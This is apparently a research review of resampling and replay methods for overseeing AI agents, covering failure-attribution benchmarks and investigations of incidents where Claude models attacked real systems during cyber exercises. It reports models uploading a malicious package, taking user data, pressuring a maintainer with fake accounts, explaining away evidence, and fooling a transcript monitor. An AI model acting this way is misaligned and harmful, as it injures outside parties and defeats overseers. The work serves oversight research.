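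Voting helped little because many of the errors were the same in every run. Of Claude's errors, 61% were on questions where it took a consistent path to a wrong answer. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) proposes voting as a way to reach very high reliability. It assumes that errors in separate draws are independent, on the grounds that the draws use different random seeds. Under that assumption, if each draw had a 5% chance of error, a majority of three would be wrong only 0.7% of the time.

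But new seeds don't change the probability of error at a particular prefix. Suppose an agent is always wrong on one task in twenty and always right on the others. Its average error rate is 5%, and voting removes none of the errors. If the invoice agent misreads the supplier's record the same way in every draw, a vote over a hundred draws will still return the mistake.

An overseer therefore has to check what the draws contain as well as whether they agree, because a hundred messages can agree perfectly and all omit the account number. *Don't Overthink It* (2026) describes a cheaper method that starts with a few draws and adds more only if they disagree. That suits a difficult step where the agent's draws vary, but it would stop early if the first few draws all made the same mistake. A different model, or a person with access to the supplier's record, is a better second opinion for such mistakes.

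### When the prefix already contains the misbehaviour

A high rate may show only that the overseer started resampling too late in the run. Suppose 95 of 100 draws omit the account number when the prefix ends after "the supplier must have changed banks", but only 20 of 100 do when it ends before the agent started to reason. Both estimates can be correct, because the agent seldom omits the number when it first reads the invoice but nearly always does once it has written that sentence. Overseers can avoid this mistake by resampling from several points and reporting each rate with its starting point.

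Merrill and Srivastava (2026), in *The Point of No Return*, resampled models' reasoning on a large scale. They put four reasoning models in five simulated situations that reward deception, such as selling a faulty car or negotiating a job offer, without telling the models to deceive. They picked about 14 points in each of 100,000 reasoning texts, drew 50 continuations from each point, and calculated the share that ended in deception. A search procedure concentrated the draws where that share was changing fastest.

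In some texts, a single sentence raised the probability of deception by more than 30 percentage points. The share of deceptive texts with such a sentence ranged from 16.0% for GPT-OSS-20B to 58.2% for R1-Distill Qwen-7B. On average, the first such sentence came 57% to 67% of the way through the reasoning. An overseer who resamples from a point near the end will therefore often start after deception has already become likely. The study included only situations in which the model had sometimes been honest and sometimes deceptive, so it provides little evidence about cases in which a model deceives every time.

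Sometimes no single step turns the model toward its answer. In another experiment, Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint, such as a statement that a professor favoured a particular wrong answer. They selected 40 chains of thought that ended in the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They removed the hint from the prompt, kept the first part of the reasoning, and drew 100 continuations. The more of the old reasoning they kept, the more often the model chose the hinted answer, usually without a sudden jump at any one sentence. Deleting a bad influence from the prompt is therefore not enough to remove its effect if the prefix includes reasoning that the model wrote under that influence.

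### Errors in classifying the draws

The estimate also depends on whoever or whatever sorts the draws. If a classifier recognises a share *s* of the bad ones and wrongly flags a share *f* of the good ones, the rate it reports is

reported rate = *p* × *s* + (1 − *p*) × *f*

Suppose the true rate is 2%, and the classifier catches 90% of bad messages and flags 5% of good ones. It will report 0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.05 = 6.7%, and nearly three quarters of the flagged messages will be harmless. More draws make this wrong figure more precise. An overseer who has measured *s* and *f* on hand-labelled examples can correct it:

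*p* = (reported rate − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

For rare behaviour, it's simpler for a person to read every flagged draw, although this does not recover the ones the classifier missed.

False alarms matter most when the number of draws is large. In the experiment by Angell and colleagues, a judge that wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000 would have flagged at least one reply to 63% of requests, even if the model were perfectly safe. The actual judge was probably more accurate, since it flagged replies from Olmo-3-7B to only 17.9% of requests. If it made mistakes at a similar rate with each model, false alarms can explain only a small part of Llama-3.1-8B's 74.0%.

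In Mehta's study, scoring errors reversed one result. On the hardest questions, three of the four models seemed to do worse when their runs were consistent, partly because the scoring program had rejected correct answers over small differences in form, such as "Pasek and Paul" instead of "Pasek & Paul". With more lenient scoring, consistent runs did at least as well as inconsistent ones for all four models.

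Where possible, the rule should depend on facts that a program can check. Merrill and Srivastava designed their situations this way. A bluff in their card game counts as deceptive if the announced cards differ from the ones played, so nobody has to judge the model's tone. For the invoice agent, a program can search each message for the new account number, though it could still miss a deceptive message that includes the number but presents it as the supplier's usual account.

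### When the draws are nearly identical

At some steps, the model assigns nearly all the probability to one action. In *Robustness Analysis of Agentic AI to Inconsistent and Incomplete Tool Responses*, Xu, Pedersen and colleagues (2026) calculated the probabilities that Qwen3-8B assigned to 17 possible next actions at 53 points in simulated customer service tasks. They measured the spread of these probabilities as entropy, which is zero when one action is certain and about 2.83 when all 17 are equally likely. The median entropy was about 0.005. With only two possible actions, that would mean the likelier one had a probability above 99.9%.

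A hundred draws from such a point would usually all produce the same action. An overseer who wants to know *p* can then conclude that it is close to 0% or 100%, after checking that the software isn't returning a stored reply or using the same random seed each time. Xu and colleagues measured only which tool the model would use or whether it would reply to the user, so two replies count as the same action even if only one mentions the account number.

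For short actions, an overseer with access to the model's token probabilities can read off the chance of each tool call directly. This takes less compute than resampling and reveals chances far too small to detect in a hundred samples. It is harder when the model reasons before it acts, because the probability of the action then depends on which of countless possible chains of thought it writes first.

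Near-identical draws are a bigger problem for counterfactual importance, which needs continuations where the resampled sentence differs from the original. As Du and colleagues point out, the estimate becomes very noisy when there are few of these, and with none it can't be computed. A higher temperature would produce more variety, but the results would then describe the model at a setting the agent never used. Resampling from an earlier point, where the model still has several plausible ways to continue, adds variety without changing the temperature.

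## Can replay find the step where a run went wrong?

Resampling the invoice agent's message to the manager shows how often the agent leaves out the account number. Once money has gone to the wrong account, an overseer also needs to know whether that message caused the error. Correcting any one of several steps, from the agent's assumption that the supplier had changed banks to the transfer itself, might have prevented the error.

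### Why the transcript is not enough

Saying which step made a run fail is a causal claim. *DoVer* (Ma, Zhang et al., 2025) gives the definition used in Who&When, a widely used collection of failed agent runs. A step is the "decisive error" if the run would have succeeded had the agent acted correctly there. But the transcript records only the run in which the agent acted wrongly, so a reader has to guess whether a correct action would have led to success.

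People make different guesses about which step went wrong. Ma and colleagues reviewed 29 of the Who&When labels and considered 14 of them uncertain. In some runs, the agents had tried several plans in turn, each with its own mistake, and in others, one agent had given a bad instruction that another carried out badly. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) likewise reports that such runs often have several plausible faulty steps.

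A method that never reads the run can also score well against the labels. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) tested a rule that always names the last step. In customer service tasks where most of the failed agents had given up, the rule matched the labels 67% to 96% of the time. An agent that gives up has often done nothing to put the goal out of reach, so labeling the step where it stopped is only a convention. In 596 failed runs by one model, they used replay to look for the first database change after which the task could no longer succeed. Only 66 runs had one, and on failures with such a change, the last-step rule did little better than chance.

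### Replacing one step

Replay can test the claim directly:

1. Restore the state just before the suspected step.
2. Carry out a different action in place of the agent's own.
3. Let the same agent continue alone to the end, several times.
4. Repeat the procedure with the original action left in place.
5. Compare the two success rates.

For the invoice agent, the substitute could be a message that shows the manager both account numbers. A continuation succeeds if no money goes to an unconfirmed account. With the original message, 2 of 10 continuations succeed, because the agent reconsiders before it pays, and 8 of 10 succeed with the substitute. The estimated effect is 80% − 20% = 60 percentage points, with a 95% interval of roughly 16 to 80 points.

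This is good evidence that the new message helps, but how much it helps is uncertain. The result also doesn't show that the trouble began with the original message. The agent had already decided that the supplier must have changed banks, and making it reread the supplier's record before it decided that might have worked just as well. A vaguer substitute might not have helped, and a different simulated manager might have replied differently. If the overseer tried twenty substitutes and kept the best, that substitute's score is partly luck, and the overseer needs to retest it on a fresh set of continuations. *CausalFlow* (2026) looks for the smallest change that turns a failure into a success, which makes it easier to tell which part of an action mattered.

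The original action has to be tested too, because a rerun can end differently without any correction. Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Repair or Resample?*, reran 54 successful runs three times each, and 39 of the 54 failed at least once. They also reran 536 failed runs from the start, without any guidance, and 6.9% succeeded within three attempts. One of these tasks asked how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve. The agents did not find the weather data in either run, but in the rerun they guessed 30% from general knowledge, and the test accepted that answer.

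Luan and colleagues then restored each failed run to a step that showed signs of trouble and added advice about the problem. A single attempt repaired 20.2% of the failures, compared with 3.7% for an intervention at a random step. The experiment doesn't separate the benefit of choosing the right step from the benefit of the advice.

### ReplayRCA: diagnosis after the event

Canale and Soulis's ReplayRCA benchmark scores diagnoses by step substitution. Agents work in a simulated retailer with 15 tools for actions such as reading policies, issuing refunds and adjusting stock. They compensate customers for late deliveries, carry out product recalls and record damaged goods. The tasks contain traps, including outdated policies, customers with the same name and, at the hardest level, details that appear only in QR codes or handwriting. A program checks that the final records are exactly right,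 including refunds to the cent.

Four small models attempted the tasks: DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, Qwen 3.8 Flash, GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5. Canale and Soulis kept only failures that the agent repeated in most fresh attempts and rarely recovered from after a restart. This left 62 failed runs, averaging 66 steps. DeepSeek accounted for 41 of them and Qwen for none.

Thirteen models were then given each run and told that it had failed, but not why. Each model had to name one step and one replacement action. Its score was how much the replacement raised the agent's success rate compared with continuations that kept the original action. The software removed or shortened free text in the replacement so that the model couldn't give the agent advice.

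Grok 4.7 had the highest average score, 51.3 percentage points, and Claude Haiku 5.5 had the lowest, 32.3. These scores don't establish a ranking, because none of the 78 differences between pairs of models was statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. The Claude models also ran below their highest reasoning setting, and Haiku's score rose to 47.4 at the highest setting.

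Many diagnoses failed the test. Even after Grok's corrections, 44% of continuations failed, and five runs were not repaired by any model. In one run, the agent had calculated a customer's refunds correctly but sent an incomplete email. Nine models rewrote the email, and for each, four or five out of five continuations then succeeded, compared with one out of five with the original email. Gemini 3.8 Flash instead placed the error one step earlier, in the refund, and changed the amount. All five continuations then failed, although three out of five had succeeded with the original refund.

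How often a model agreed with the others about which step went wrong only weakly predicted how well it repaired runs. GPT-6 Astra chose the most popular step more often than any other model, in 87% of runs, but ranked eighth at repair. GPT-6.1 Sol's score fell from 45.2 to 28.1 when the researchers made it always replace the last step.

Ma and colleagues obtained similar results with agents that researched questions on the web. A language model proposed what had gone wrong in a run and edited the run to fix it, and the agents then continued each edited run three times. Of 234 such hypotheses, 21% led to success in at least two continuations, and another 7% led to clear progress. About 20% were refuted, meaning that the agents carried out the change but made little progress. In one of these, the model claimed that an agent had failed to find a data file that the agent had already opened. The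 remaining 53% were inconclusive, often because the agents couldn't or didn't follow the new instruction. The scoring didn't include a control that repeated the runs with the original step unchanged, so some of the successes may be due to a lucky second attempt.

### ReplayRCA: live oversight

In the live test, five models supervised the same 62 failing runs and 25 runs that were heading for success, without knowing which was which. They could replace one irreversible action per run before the agent carried it out. The repair scores below are for the failing runs, in percentage points:

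| Model | Repair after the event | Repair during the run | Interventions in the 25 successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 47.1 | 45.5 | 2 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Not tested | 43.5 | 3 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 32.3 | 35.5 | 1 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 37.1 | 32.9 | 8 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 45.2 | 30.6 | 3 |

The average scores over all 87 runs, with five points deducted for each intervention, ranged from 18.1 for Sol to 29.1 for Gemini. DeepSeek, a small model with public weights, did about as well as Gemini.

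Every supervisor intervened in at least 59 of the 62 failing runs, so the difference came mainly from what they did and when. Sol was the only model whose live score differed clearly from its score after the event. It made the agent read something, such as a document or an order, in 81% of its interventions, compared with 41% to 48% for the other models. It also tended to step in early, so the agent still had to make the later decision itself and could repeat its mistake. A company that chose a live supervisor by how well each model explains past failures might therefore choose badly, though this evidence comes from one model in one simulated business.

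The number of false alarms might be low because a supervisor recognised Qwen's style, since Qwen produced 18 of the 25 successful runs and none of the failures. Canale and Soulis added six successful runs by the other agents and found no sign of this. The agents also made honest mistakes, and a supervisor may find it harder to stop an agent that is trying to hide what it does.

Intervening before an irreversible action can prevent the kind of damage that models had to work around in their *SecondChance* repairs. But it requires a call to the supervisor before every such action, an average of 17 calls per run.

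### The value of a step

Substitution requires a suspected step and something to replace it with. He, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *What Process Evaluation of Coding Agents Actually Measures*, describe an estimator that needs neither. It has the agent continue several times from successive points in a run. The value of a step is the average outcome of the continuations started after it minus the average outcome of those started before it. Du and colleagues applied the same subtraction to steps in a chain of thought.

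Suppose 5 of 10 continuations succeed when the invoice agent starts just before its message, and 2 of 10 succeed when it starts just after. The value of the message is 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3. This 30-point drop is smaller than the 60-point gap in the substitution test because the message is compared with what the agent usually writes at that point, which is sometimes just as bad, rather than with a corrected message. The value also includes the effect of any response to the message, such as the manager's reply.

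If the averages are exact, the values of all the steps add up to the final outcome minus the chance of success at the start. For example, if the agent started with a 70% chance of success and failed, the values add up to −0.7.

Subtracting neighbouring points also avoids blaming a harmless early step, a mistake that Shah (2026) describes in *Causal Agent Replay*. Opening the invoice does no harm, but restarting the invoice agent before that step may rescue many runs because the agent gets another chance to write a good message later. Shah avoids the mistake by blaming the latest step at which resampling still measurably improves the outcome.

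He et al. tested their estimator on a coding agent that had to find the files responsible for a software bug. They sampled eight continuations from each of 190 points in 38 runs. The experiment used 1,901 replays and took 12.7 hours. About 5% of the estimated step effects passed the usual significance threshold, about as many as chance alone would produce, and none remained significant after correction for multiple tests.

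Some steps may still have mattered. Eight continuations can reveal only large effects, and the agent found all the right files in 94% of the study's 499 tasks, which left little room for improvement. ReplayRCA used runs that failed reliably and tested one strong suspicion at a time. An overseer with a limited budget will probably learn more from this approach than from measuring every step.

He and colleagues also found that a language model judging the transcript blamed later steps when the transcript included the end of the run. On average, it chose a step 21% of the way through when given only the first 60% of the run, and 75% of the way through when given the whole run. Part of this shift was unavoidable, since a judge can't blame a step it hasn't been given.

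### When the agent always does the same thing

Ordinary replay can compare two actions only if the agent sometimes chooses each of them from the same point. He and colleagues call this condition overlap, or local positivity:

π(*a* | prefix) > 0

Here π is the agent's probability of choosing action *a* after that prefix. If the invoice agent writes the same message in every continuation, replay can't show what a better message would have achieved, so the overseer has to insert one. He and colleagues do this by carrying out the alternative action and adding its real result to the record before the agent continues. An invented result would change what the agent sees as well as what it did, so the test would not isolate the effect of the action.

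The researchers checked ten points in three runs, with four to six replays at each. At five of these points, the agent chose the same action in every replay. In one run, its choice varied at two points in the middle but not at the points before and after them, so an overseer has to check each point separately. Ten points are too few to estimate how common such variation is. Six replays can also miss an action that the agent seldom chooses.

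Forcing in an action the agent would never have chosen can show that the correction works, but the agent may behave unusually after a step so unlike its own. ReplayRCA avoids the overlap problem by forcing in every replacement, so it measures how well a repair works rather than how the agent's own choices vary.

### When several errors are needed

Suppose the bad payment required two errors. The agent left the account number out of its message, and later it skipped a check of the account holder's name. Correcting either step would have stopped the payment, so each error seems to account for the whole failure, and their shares add up to 200%. If the overseer instead lets the agent redo one step while the other is also free to change, both errors may seem to matter little.

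Shah divides the blame using Shapley values, a method from game theory. The method adds the original errors to the run one at a time, in every possible order, and averages how much each one raises the failure rate. In the invoice example, whichever error comes first adds nothing and the second adds everything:

share of each error = ½ × 0 + ½ × 100% = 50%

In an artificial test with one harmless step and two errors that were both needed to cause the failure, Shah's program gave the errors scores of 0.44 and 0.45 and the harmless step a score near zero. The correct total was 0.91. Shah validated the method only on artificial models of this kind, where the causes are known in advance.

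Step substitution works less well when the agent made two errors that were each enough to ruin the run. Correcting one leaves the other in place, so neither correction seems to help. This may explain why some ReplayRCA runs were hard to repair. The 13 runs with at least three kinds of error in the final records averaged 13.4 points, compared with 42.9 over all 62 runs.

*Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) defines where a run went wrong as a set of steps instead of a single one. The number of runs needed to test sets by replay grows quickly. Ten suspected steps form 45 pairs, and ten continuations for each pair would take 450 runs, not counting control runs or sets of three.

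## What can resampling establish after a real incident?

In a benchmark, a program can check whether a different action would have made the run succeed. After a real incident, investigators can't repeat the run against the company it harmed, and they want to know both where the agent went wrong and why it acted as it did. Anthropic faced both problems in the summer of 2026, when it investigated the break-ins by its Claude models. Its explanation changed within six weeks, partly because of resampling.

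### Two explanations of the same incidents

Anthropic disclosed three incidents on July 30 in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), and a fourth in its September assessment. All four happened during capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional company's computers and find a hidden piece of data. The prompts told the models they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. The prompts set no limits on where the models could look for the data.

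- Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database.
- Claude Opus 4.7, in four separate runs, attacked a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional one and took user data.
- An internal research model lost contact with its assigned target and broke into an unrelated company's system. It stopped after recognising that the company was real.
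- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 entered another outside system after it had tried to abandon its task and failed.

In July, Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The models had false information about the internet, so they mistook the real systems they found for parts of the exercise. Only the newest of the three models stopped once it recognised a real target. Anthropic called this consistent with more advanced models behaving better, but warned against concluding much from three isolated cases.

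A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also identified two failures in the models themselves: "motivated reasoning" about whether the internet was real, and a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. The company had not yet determined whether the models had knowingly disregarded signs that their targets were real, and it planned to investigate this with resampling and tools for inspecting the models' internal activity.

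The September 9 assessment still identified both failures, which it called biased reasoning and recklessness. Anthropic published its July account six days after identifying the incidents, and now considers that account too strong because it relied on what Claude said it believed. The configuration mistake is still part of the explanation, since the incidents would not have happened in an isolated environment. But the models had plenty of evidence that they were attacking real systems, and they mostly ignored it or explained it away.

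### How the investigators worked

The investigators first read each model's chain of thought alongside its actions. This showed them each model's stated reasons, but a chain of thought doesn't always include what influenced the model.

They also simulated interruptions by cutting transcripts at chosen points, inserting a message from a human, and sampling the model's reply. The message might ask whether the model's actions could affect real people. The method's main weakness is that the reply depends on how the question is worded. The models often replied differently to "What's going on?" than to "Are you connected to the real internet?" A pointed question can also give the model an idea it didn't have. If an overseer asks the invoice agent whether the manager knows about the new account, the agent may notice the omission for the first time.

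For edited resampling, the investigators let the model continue for one or more turns, and a second model judged whether the first still took the harmful action. The inserted text and simulated tool results cannot perfectly match the original environment, and bad behaviour already in the prefix can carry over into the continuations.

The remaining two tools were interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal activity. Natural language autoencoders turn this activity into a paragraph of text, but the text can contain invented details. The template lens measures how closely the activity resembles the activity that usually precedes a given word, so it produces only scores for single words.

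The investigators used language models to classify thousands of outputs, so Anthropic has more confidence in differences between conditions than in any single rate. A classifier that is too strict, for example, will usually be too strict both with and without the edit.

The company trusts the chain of thought and the answers to questions most, because researchers have the most experience with them. It is less certain how to interpret the resampling and interpretability results. This ranking is debatable, because the July mistake came from trusting the chain of thought. Resampling can measure what a model does without relying on the model to give an honest account of its reasons.

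### Mythos 5 and the evidence it explained away

Mythos 5 kept writing that it was in a simulation. To find out whether it could recognise evidence to the contrary, the investigators showed each tool result from the incident, without its context, to a separate instance of the same model. These instances judged 79% of the results to be from real systems. In the original run, the model had clearly treated only three results, about 1%, as real. It had treated 72% as part of the simulation and had not addressed the question for the other 27%.

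The two conditions differ in more than context, because the separate instances had to answer a question that the original model could ignore. But that can't explain the 72%, where the original model did take a position, usually the opposite one.

In the interrupted transcripts, Mythos 5 acknowledged a possible effect on the real world in up to 88% of replies shortly after it committed to uploading the package. By action 250 of about 1,880, the figure had fallen to roughly 15%, and it later dropped to nearly zero, even though the evidence was growing. When the harness shortened the conversation for the second time, the rate jumped to about 40%. The model had learned nothing new about the internet at that moment, which suggests that the accumulated record of its own work had been influencing its answers.

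Other biases were smaller. The model acknowledged possible harm in 27% of replies when the question came as a private note that no operator would read, and in 13% otherwise. When it admitted some chance of harm and the investigators asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission in 56% of cases and stopped or limited its actions in only 7%.

Edited resampling was most useful for showing what would have changed the model's behaviour, which none of these answers shows. The investigators chose two points before the harm, one while the model was still exploring its surroundings and one when it was about to commit to the upload. At each point, they edited a tool result to look more real or more simulated, or left it unchanged, and then generated five more turns.

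At the later point, signs of a real system raised the share of continuations in which the model wrote that the internet might be real from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside its permitted environment stayed at about 45%. At the earlier point, it acted outside that environment in 74% to 89% of continuations across the three conditions, with no clear effect of the evidence. When asked a question added at the end of the continuations, the model acknowledged a real effect 17% of the time after signs of a real system, 10% with no edit and 3% after signs of a simulation. The 17% and 10% figures are too uncertain to distinguish, but the direction is the same.

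With a more explicit edit, which put a line in the tool result stating that the host was on the public internet, Mythos 5 never continued with its original way of uploading the package. In 22% of these continuations, it looked for a simulated place to upload the package instead. So its behavior did depend somewhat on whether the target was real, but it took an explicit statement to stop the original upload.

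The investigators also inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope, and varied how many of the model's own turns came between the reminder and the harmful action:

| Turns between the reminder and the action | Continuations in which the model stopped |
|---|---|
| No reminder | 0% |
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |

Anthropic calls this a momentum effect, meaning the model's own continued activity overrides the instruction. The reminder might also lose its effect because it is further back in the text. Inserting three turns of unrelated material between the reminder and the action would help distinguish the two explanations. Either way, an overseer shouldn't expect one sentence about scope to keep the model within it for the rest of a run with hundreds of actions.

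### Would the internal research model have stopped again?

The internal research model behaved more carefully at first. Its assigned target shut down automatically after 24 hours, and the model reached the public internet while searching for it. It then used about 50,000 tokens to test whether this internet was real, and concluded that it was inside a complete replica.

Some of the evidence was ambiguous, such as replies that arrived implausibly fast. Still, separate instances of the model judged 66% of the observations to be signs of the real internet, compared with 31% in the run itself. When the investigators resampled this period, the model reached the same wrong conclusion 75% of the time. The original conclusion therefore reflected a tendency at that point in the run rather than an unlucky draw.

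Its later decision to stop was much less typical. The investigators generated continuations of up to ten actions from the point where the model had recognised a real company, and it stopped in only 5.5% of them. If Anthropic had seen one of the other continuations in July, it would probably have reported that none of the three models stopped, so the encouraging comparison between older and newer models depended on one rare outcome.

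The 5.5% does not mean that the model would have continued forever in the remaining cases. Suppose each further stretch of ten actions gives it a fresh and independent 5.5% chance of stopping. Over ten stretches, the chance that it stops at least once is

1 − (1 − 0.055)¹⁰ ≈ 43%

However, the decisions may not be independent. A belief that the company is part of the exercise, for example, may keep the model going in every stretch, not only the first. If the outcome of the first stretch determines the rest, the overall chance stays near 5.5%. Anthropic does not know which case is closer to the truth, but continuing the same branches for 100 actions instead of ten would help to find out. The chance may also vary between stretches, because the model had just seen the company's name when the measurement began and might not see evidence this clear again.

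The investigators then tested what the decision depended on. In some of their edits, they supplied the beginning of the model's reasoning as a prefill, which is text inserted into the model's turn that the model then continues.

| Change to the transcript | Continuations in which the model stopped within ten actions |
|---|---|
| None | 5.5% |
| Company's name and other details made to look fictitious | 0% |
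| Prefill stating that the situation is simulated | 0% |
| Neutral prefill | 14% |
| Prefill stating that the situation is real | 100% |

The neutral prefill is a valuable control because it asserted nothing about the target, yet it raised the observed rate to 14%. The 100% in the last row should therefore be compared with 14%, which is still a very large difference. But the inserted statement was also the newest text in the model's context, where the scope reminder had been most effective for Mythos 5. A remark in the model's reasoning fifty actions earlier might have had much less effect.

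The drop from 5.5% to zero is small in absolute terms, but the prefills point in the same direction.

One edit suggested a practical remedy. The investigators changed the instructions to let the model end the task without penalty if its environment had failed. The model then did so every time within four turns of finding its target gone. When they resampled from the later period of deliberation, it ended the task within ten turns in 40% of continuations. The incident with the early version of Opus 4.6 fits this pattern, since that model tried eight times to abandon its task with a command that didn't work. The investigators have not yet resampled that run.

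Another edit showed why evidence alone might not be enough. When every test made clear that the internet was real, the model never attacked the targets in front of it, but it always started searching for others that might be simulated. It had no way to finish or leave the task, so it could easily have made the same mistake elsewhere.

### Opus 4.7 and the question of permission

Opus 4.7's behaviour needed a different explanation, because it wrote in its reasoning that the company's website was real and went ahead anyway. In the interrupted transcripts, it said in 89% of replies that the company was real, and in 75% that it had permission to access the system. When asked in a more open-ended way, it said the most likely explanation was that the company had an arrangement with the organisers of the exercise.

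This suggests that permission, rather than reality, was the missing consideration, and the investigators tested both:

| Evidence added to the transcript | Only read public pages or user data | Changed data, scanned the system or tried to bypass its login | Any action against the real system |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.9% | 20.8% | about 69% |
| A registration record showing a years-old business | 50.0% | 16.7% | about 67% |
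| A notice from the system prohibiting access | 20.8% | 2.1% | about 23% |
| An operator's message prohibiting access | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The registration record works as a check on the method. If inserting any text were enough to reduce the attacks, the record should have reduced them too. But only the two edits about permission had a clear effect, and they reduced the more damaging actions the most.

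When the investigators resampled key moments, the model questioned ownership or permission unprompted in only 1.5% of continuations. When they asked who had granted the permission and whether it covered a real company's live system, the model conceded every time that it had none. It could apply the rule when someone brought it up, so the failure was that it didn't look for the rule while it worked.

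Resampling therefore led to different safeguards for different models. A notice that a system is real might have helped with the internal research model but would have done little for Opus 4.7, which needed a statement that the system was off limits. Anthropic now asks the organisations that test its models to state the permitted targets and actions in every prompt. They should also phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims about the environment that may prove false.

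### A second team and another incident

Mythos 5 also caused an incident during testing by UK AISI, the British institute that develops Inspect. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer to accept it. UK AISI (2026) found that no real-world harm resulted. The institute had deliberately enabled internet access, so a configuration mistake can't explain this incident.

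Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, cut the transcript just before the model submitted the code and used the harness's normal process to summarize the conversation. They then edited the summary to add information as if the model had come across it earlier, which avoided inserting a new event into the middle of a run. From the edited summary, they either let the model continue for up to 50 turns with simulated tools or asked it about the maintainer.

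The edits stated or implied that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. After about four edits, Mythos 5's outputs more often than not described an attack as harmful and out of scope. With all 16 in place, it still attacked in every continuation the researchers observed. They then added a section with an instruction not to attack, and it attacked in 3 of 25 continuations (12%, with a 95% interval of roughly 4% to 30%).

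This looks worse than the Anthropic result, in which one explicit line always stopped the original plan, but the two studies used different incidents. Anthropic also put its line in the newest tool result, while UK AISI put its edits in a summary that moved further back as the model worked. UK AISI's 50 turns gave the model far more opportunities to attack than Anthropic's five. Järviniemi and colleagues point out that instructions about scope would normally be in the system prompt or the user's message, which a model may take more seriously than a summary.

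Other models also showed the gap between words and actions seen in Mythos 5. Seven models continued from the same point, and six of them, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, often attacked in conditions where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. The result partly depends on the wording of the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear for just three models: Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

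Järviniemi and colleagues also examined the models' justifications. Mythos 5 often concluded that the maintainer must be an AI agent because the project contained an instruction file for an AI coding assistant. Plenty of human programmers use such assistants, so the file doesn't show whether the maintainer is human or AI. Every clearly invalid argument the researchers found favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, whereas random mistakes would have gone in both directions.

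### Have newer models improved?

Anthropic used the incident transcripts to test Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 as well. It restored the points just before the original models did harm and had each model produce one turn. The approximate shares of turns in which the model didn't go ahead were:

| Transcript | Original model | Opus 5 | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 23% | 100% | 85% |
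| Internal research model | near 0% | near 0% | 75% |
| Opus 4.7 | 17% | just under 50% | 82% |

The newer models did better, except for Opus 5 on the internal research model's transcript. But Anthropic warns that these results aren't a reliable guide to how the newer models would behave in a similar exercise. Another model produced everything before the cut, and the newer model might never have reached that situation, or might have reached it through a long series of its own decisions and been more reluctant to abandon them. It might also notice that it didn't write the earlier turns.

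Resampling a single turn can also miss an attack, because a model that pauses to check something counts as not going ahead even if it would attack on the next turn. The investigators let the models continue for ten turns from the point where the internal research model had originally stopped. Mythos 5.1 stopped in about 14% of these continuations, and Opus 5 stopped in none.

The investigators' choice of transcripts also makes the comparison harder. They included each transcript because the model that produced it went wrong there, so a different model will tend to look better whether or not it is safer in general. Two older models, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, declined to go ahead about 85% of the time on the internal research model's transcript. They declined more often than Mythos 5.1 did, but few people would conclude from this that they are safer.

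If each model starts the task from the beginning, it doesn't inherit a record of earlier actions. Anthropic built simulated exercises that couldn't be solved within the permitted scope and counted the runs in which a model did something severely harmful, such as deceiving a person or breaking into an outsider's system. Over 150 runs, Mythos 5 did so in 82%, Mythos 5.1 in 33% and Opus 5 in 31%. In a separate set of coding and data tasks that the model could complete only by testing the limits of its sandbox, Mythos 5 tried to cross those limits in 59% of runs, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none.

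This is better evidence of improvement because the models made all the decisions themselves. The absolute rates are less informative, since an automated auditor ran the exercises and tried to provoke bad behaviour. Every model that did severe harm had also stated, correctly, that its surroundings were fake in some way. Anthropic therefore can't tell how often the same models would harm real systems. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence of a problem even when the model says it is in a simulation, because models in real incidents have wrongly said the same.

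### Testing monitors on the recorded runs

Because the transcripts were saved, the investigators could also test whether Anthropic's monitors would have caught the attacks. One monitor, which reviews transcripts afterwards, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions. When the investigators removed the chain of thought and left the actions and tool results, it flagged about 50%. The model's repeated statements that it was in a simulation had led the monitor to the same conclusion.

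The opposite happened with the internal research model. The monitor flagged that run mainly because the model eventually wrote about the harm it had done, and flagged nothing when it was given only the actions and results. A company could run the monitor on both versions and investigate if it flags either one, though this would double the computation and probably produce more false alarms.

In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier can block an agent's actions before they take effect. It would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions, 55% of Opus 4.7's and 7% of the internal research model's. These percentages come from a fixed record. In a live run, the first block would have changed what the agent did next, so many of the later actions might never have happened. To find out what the agent would do after a block, the investigators had to resample from that point. In a limited number of continuations,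 Opus 4.7 generally stopped attacking the real company. Mythos 5 often tried a similar action, and the classifier blocked it again.

### Causes, beliefs and intentions

These experiments show that changing one piece of information at one point in a run causes a change in how often a model goes on to do something. Permission affected Opus 4.7's behavior at the points the investigators tested, and a way to leave the task affected the internal research model's behavior. Such results can help a company write better prompts and design better exercises.

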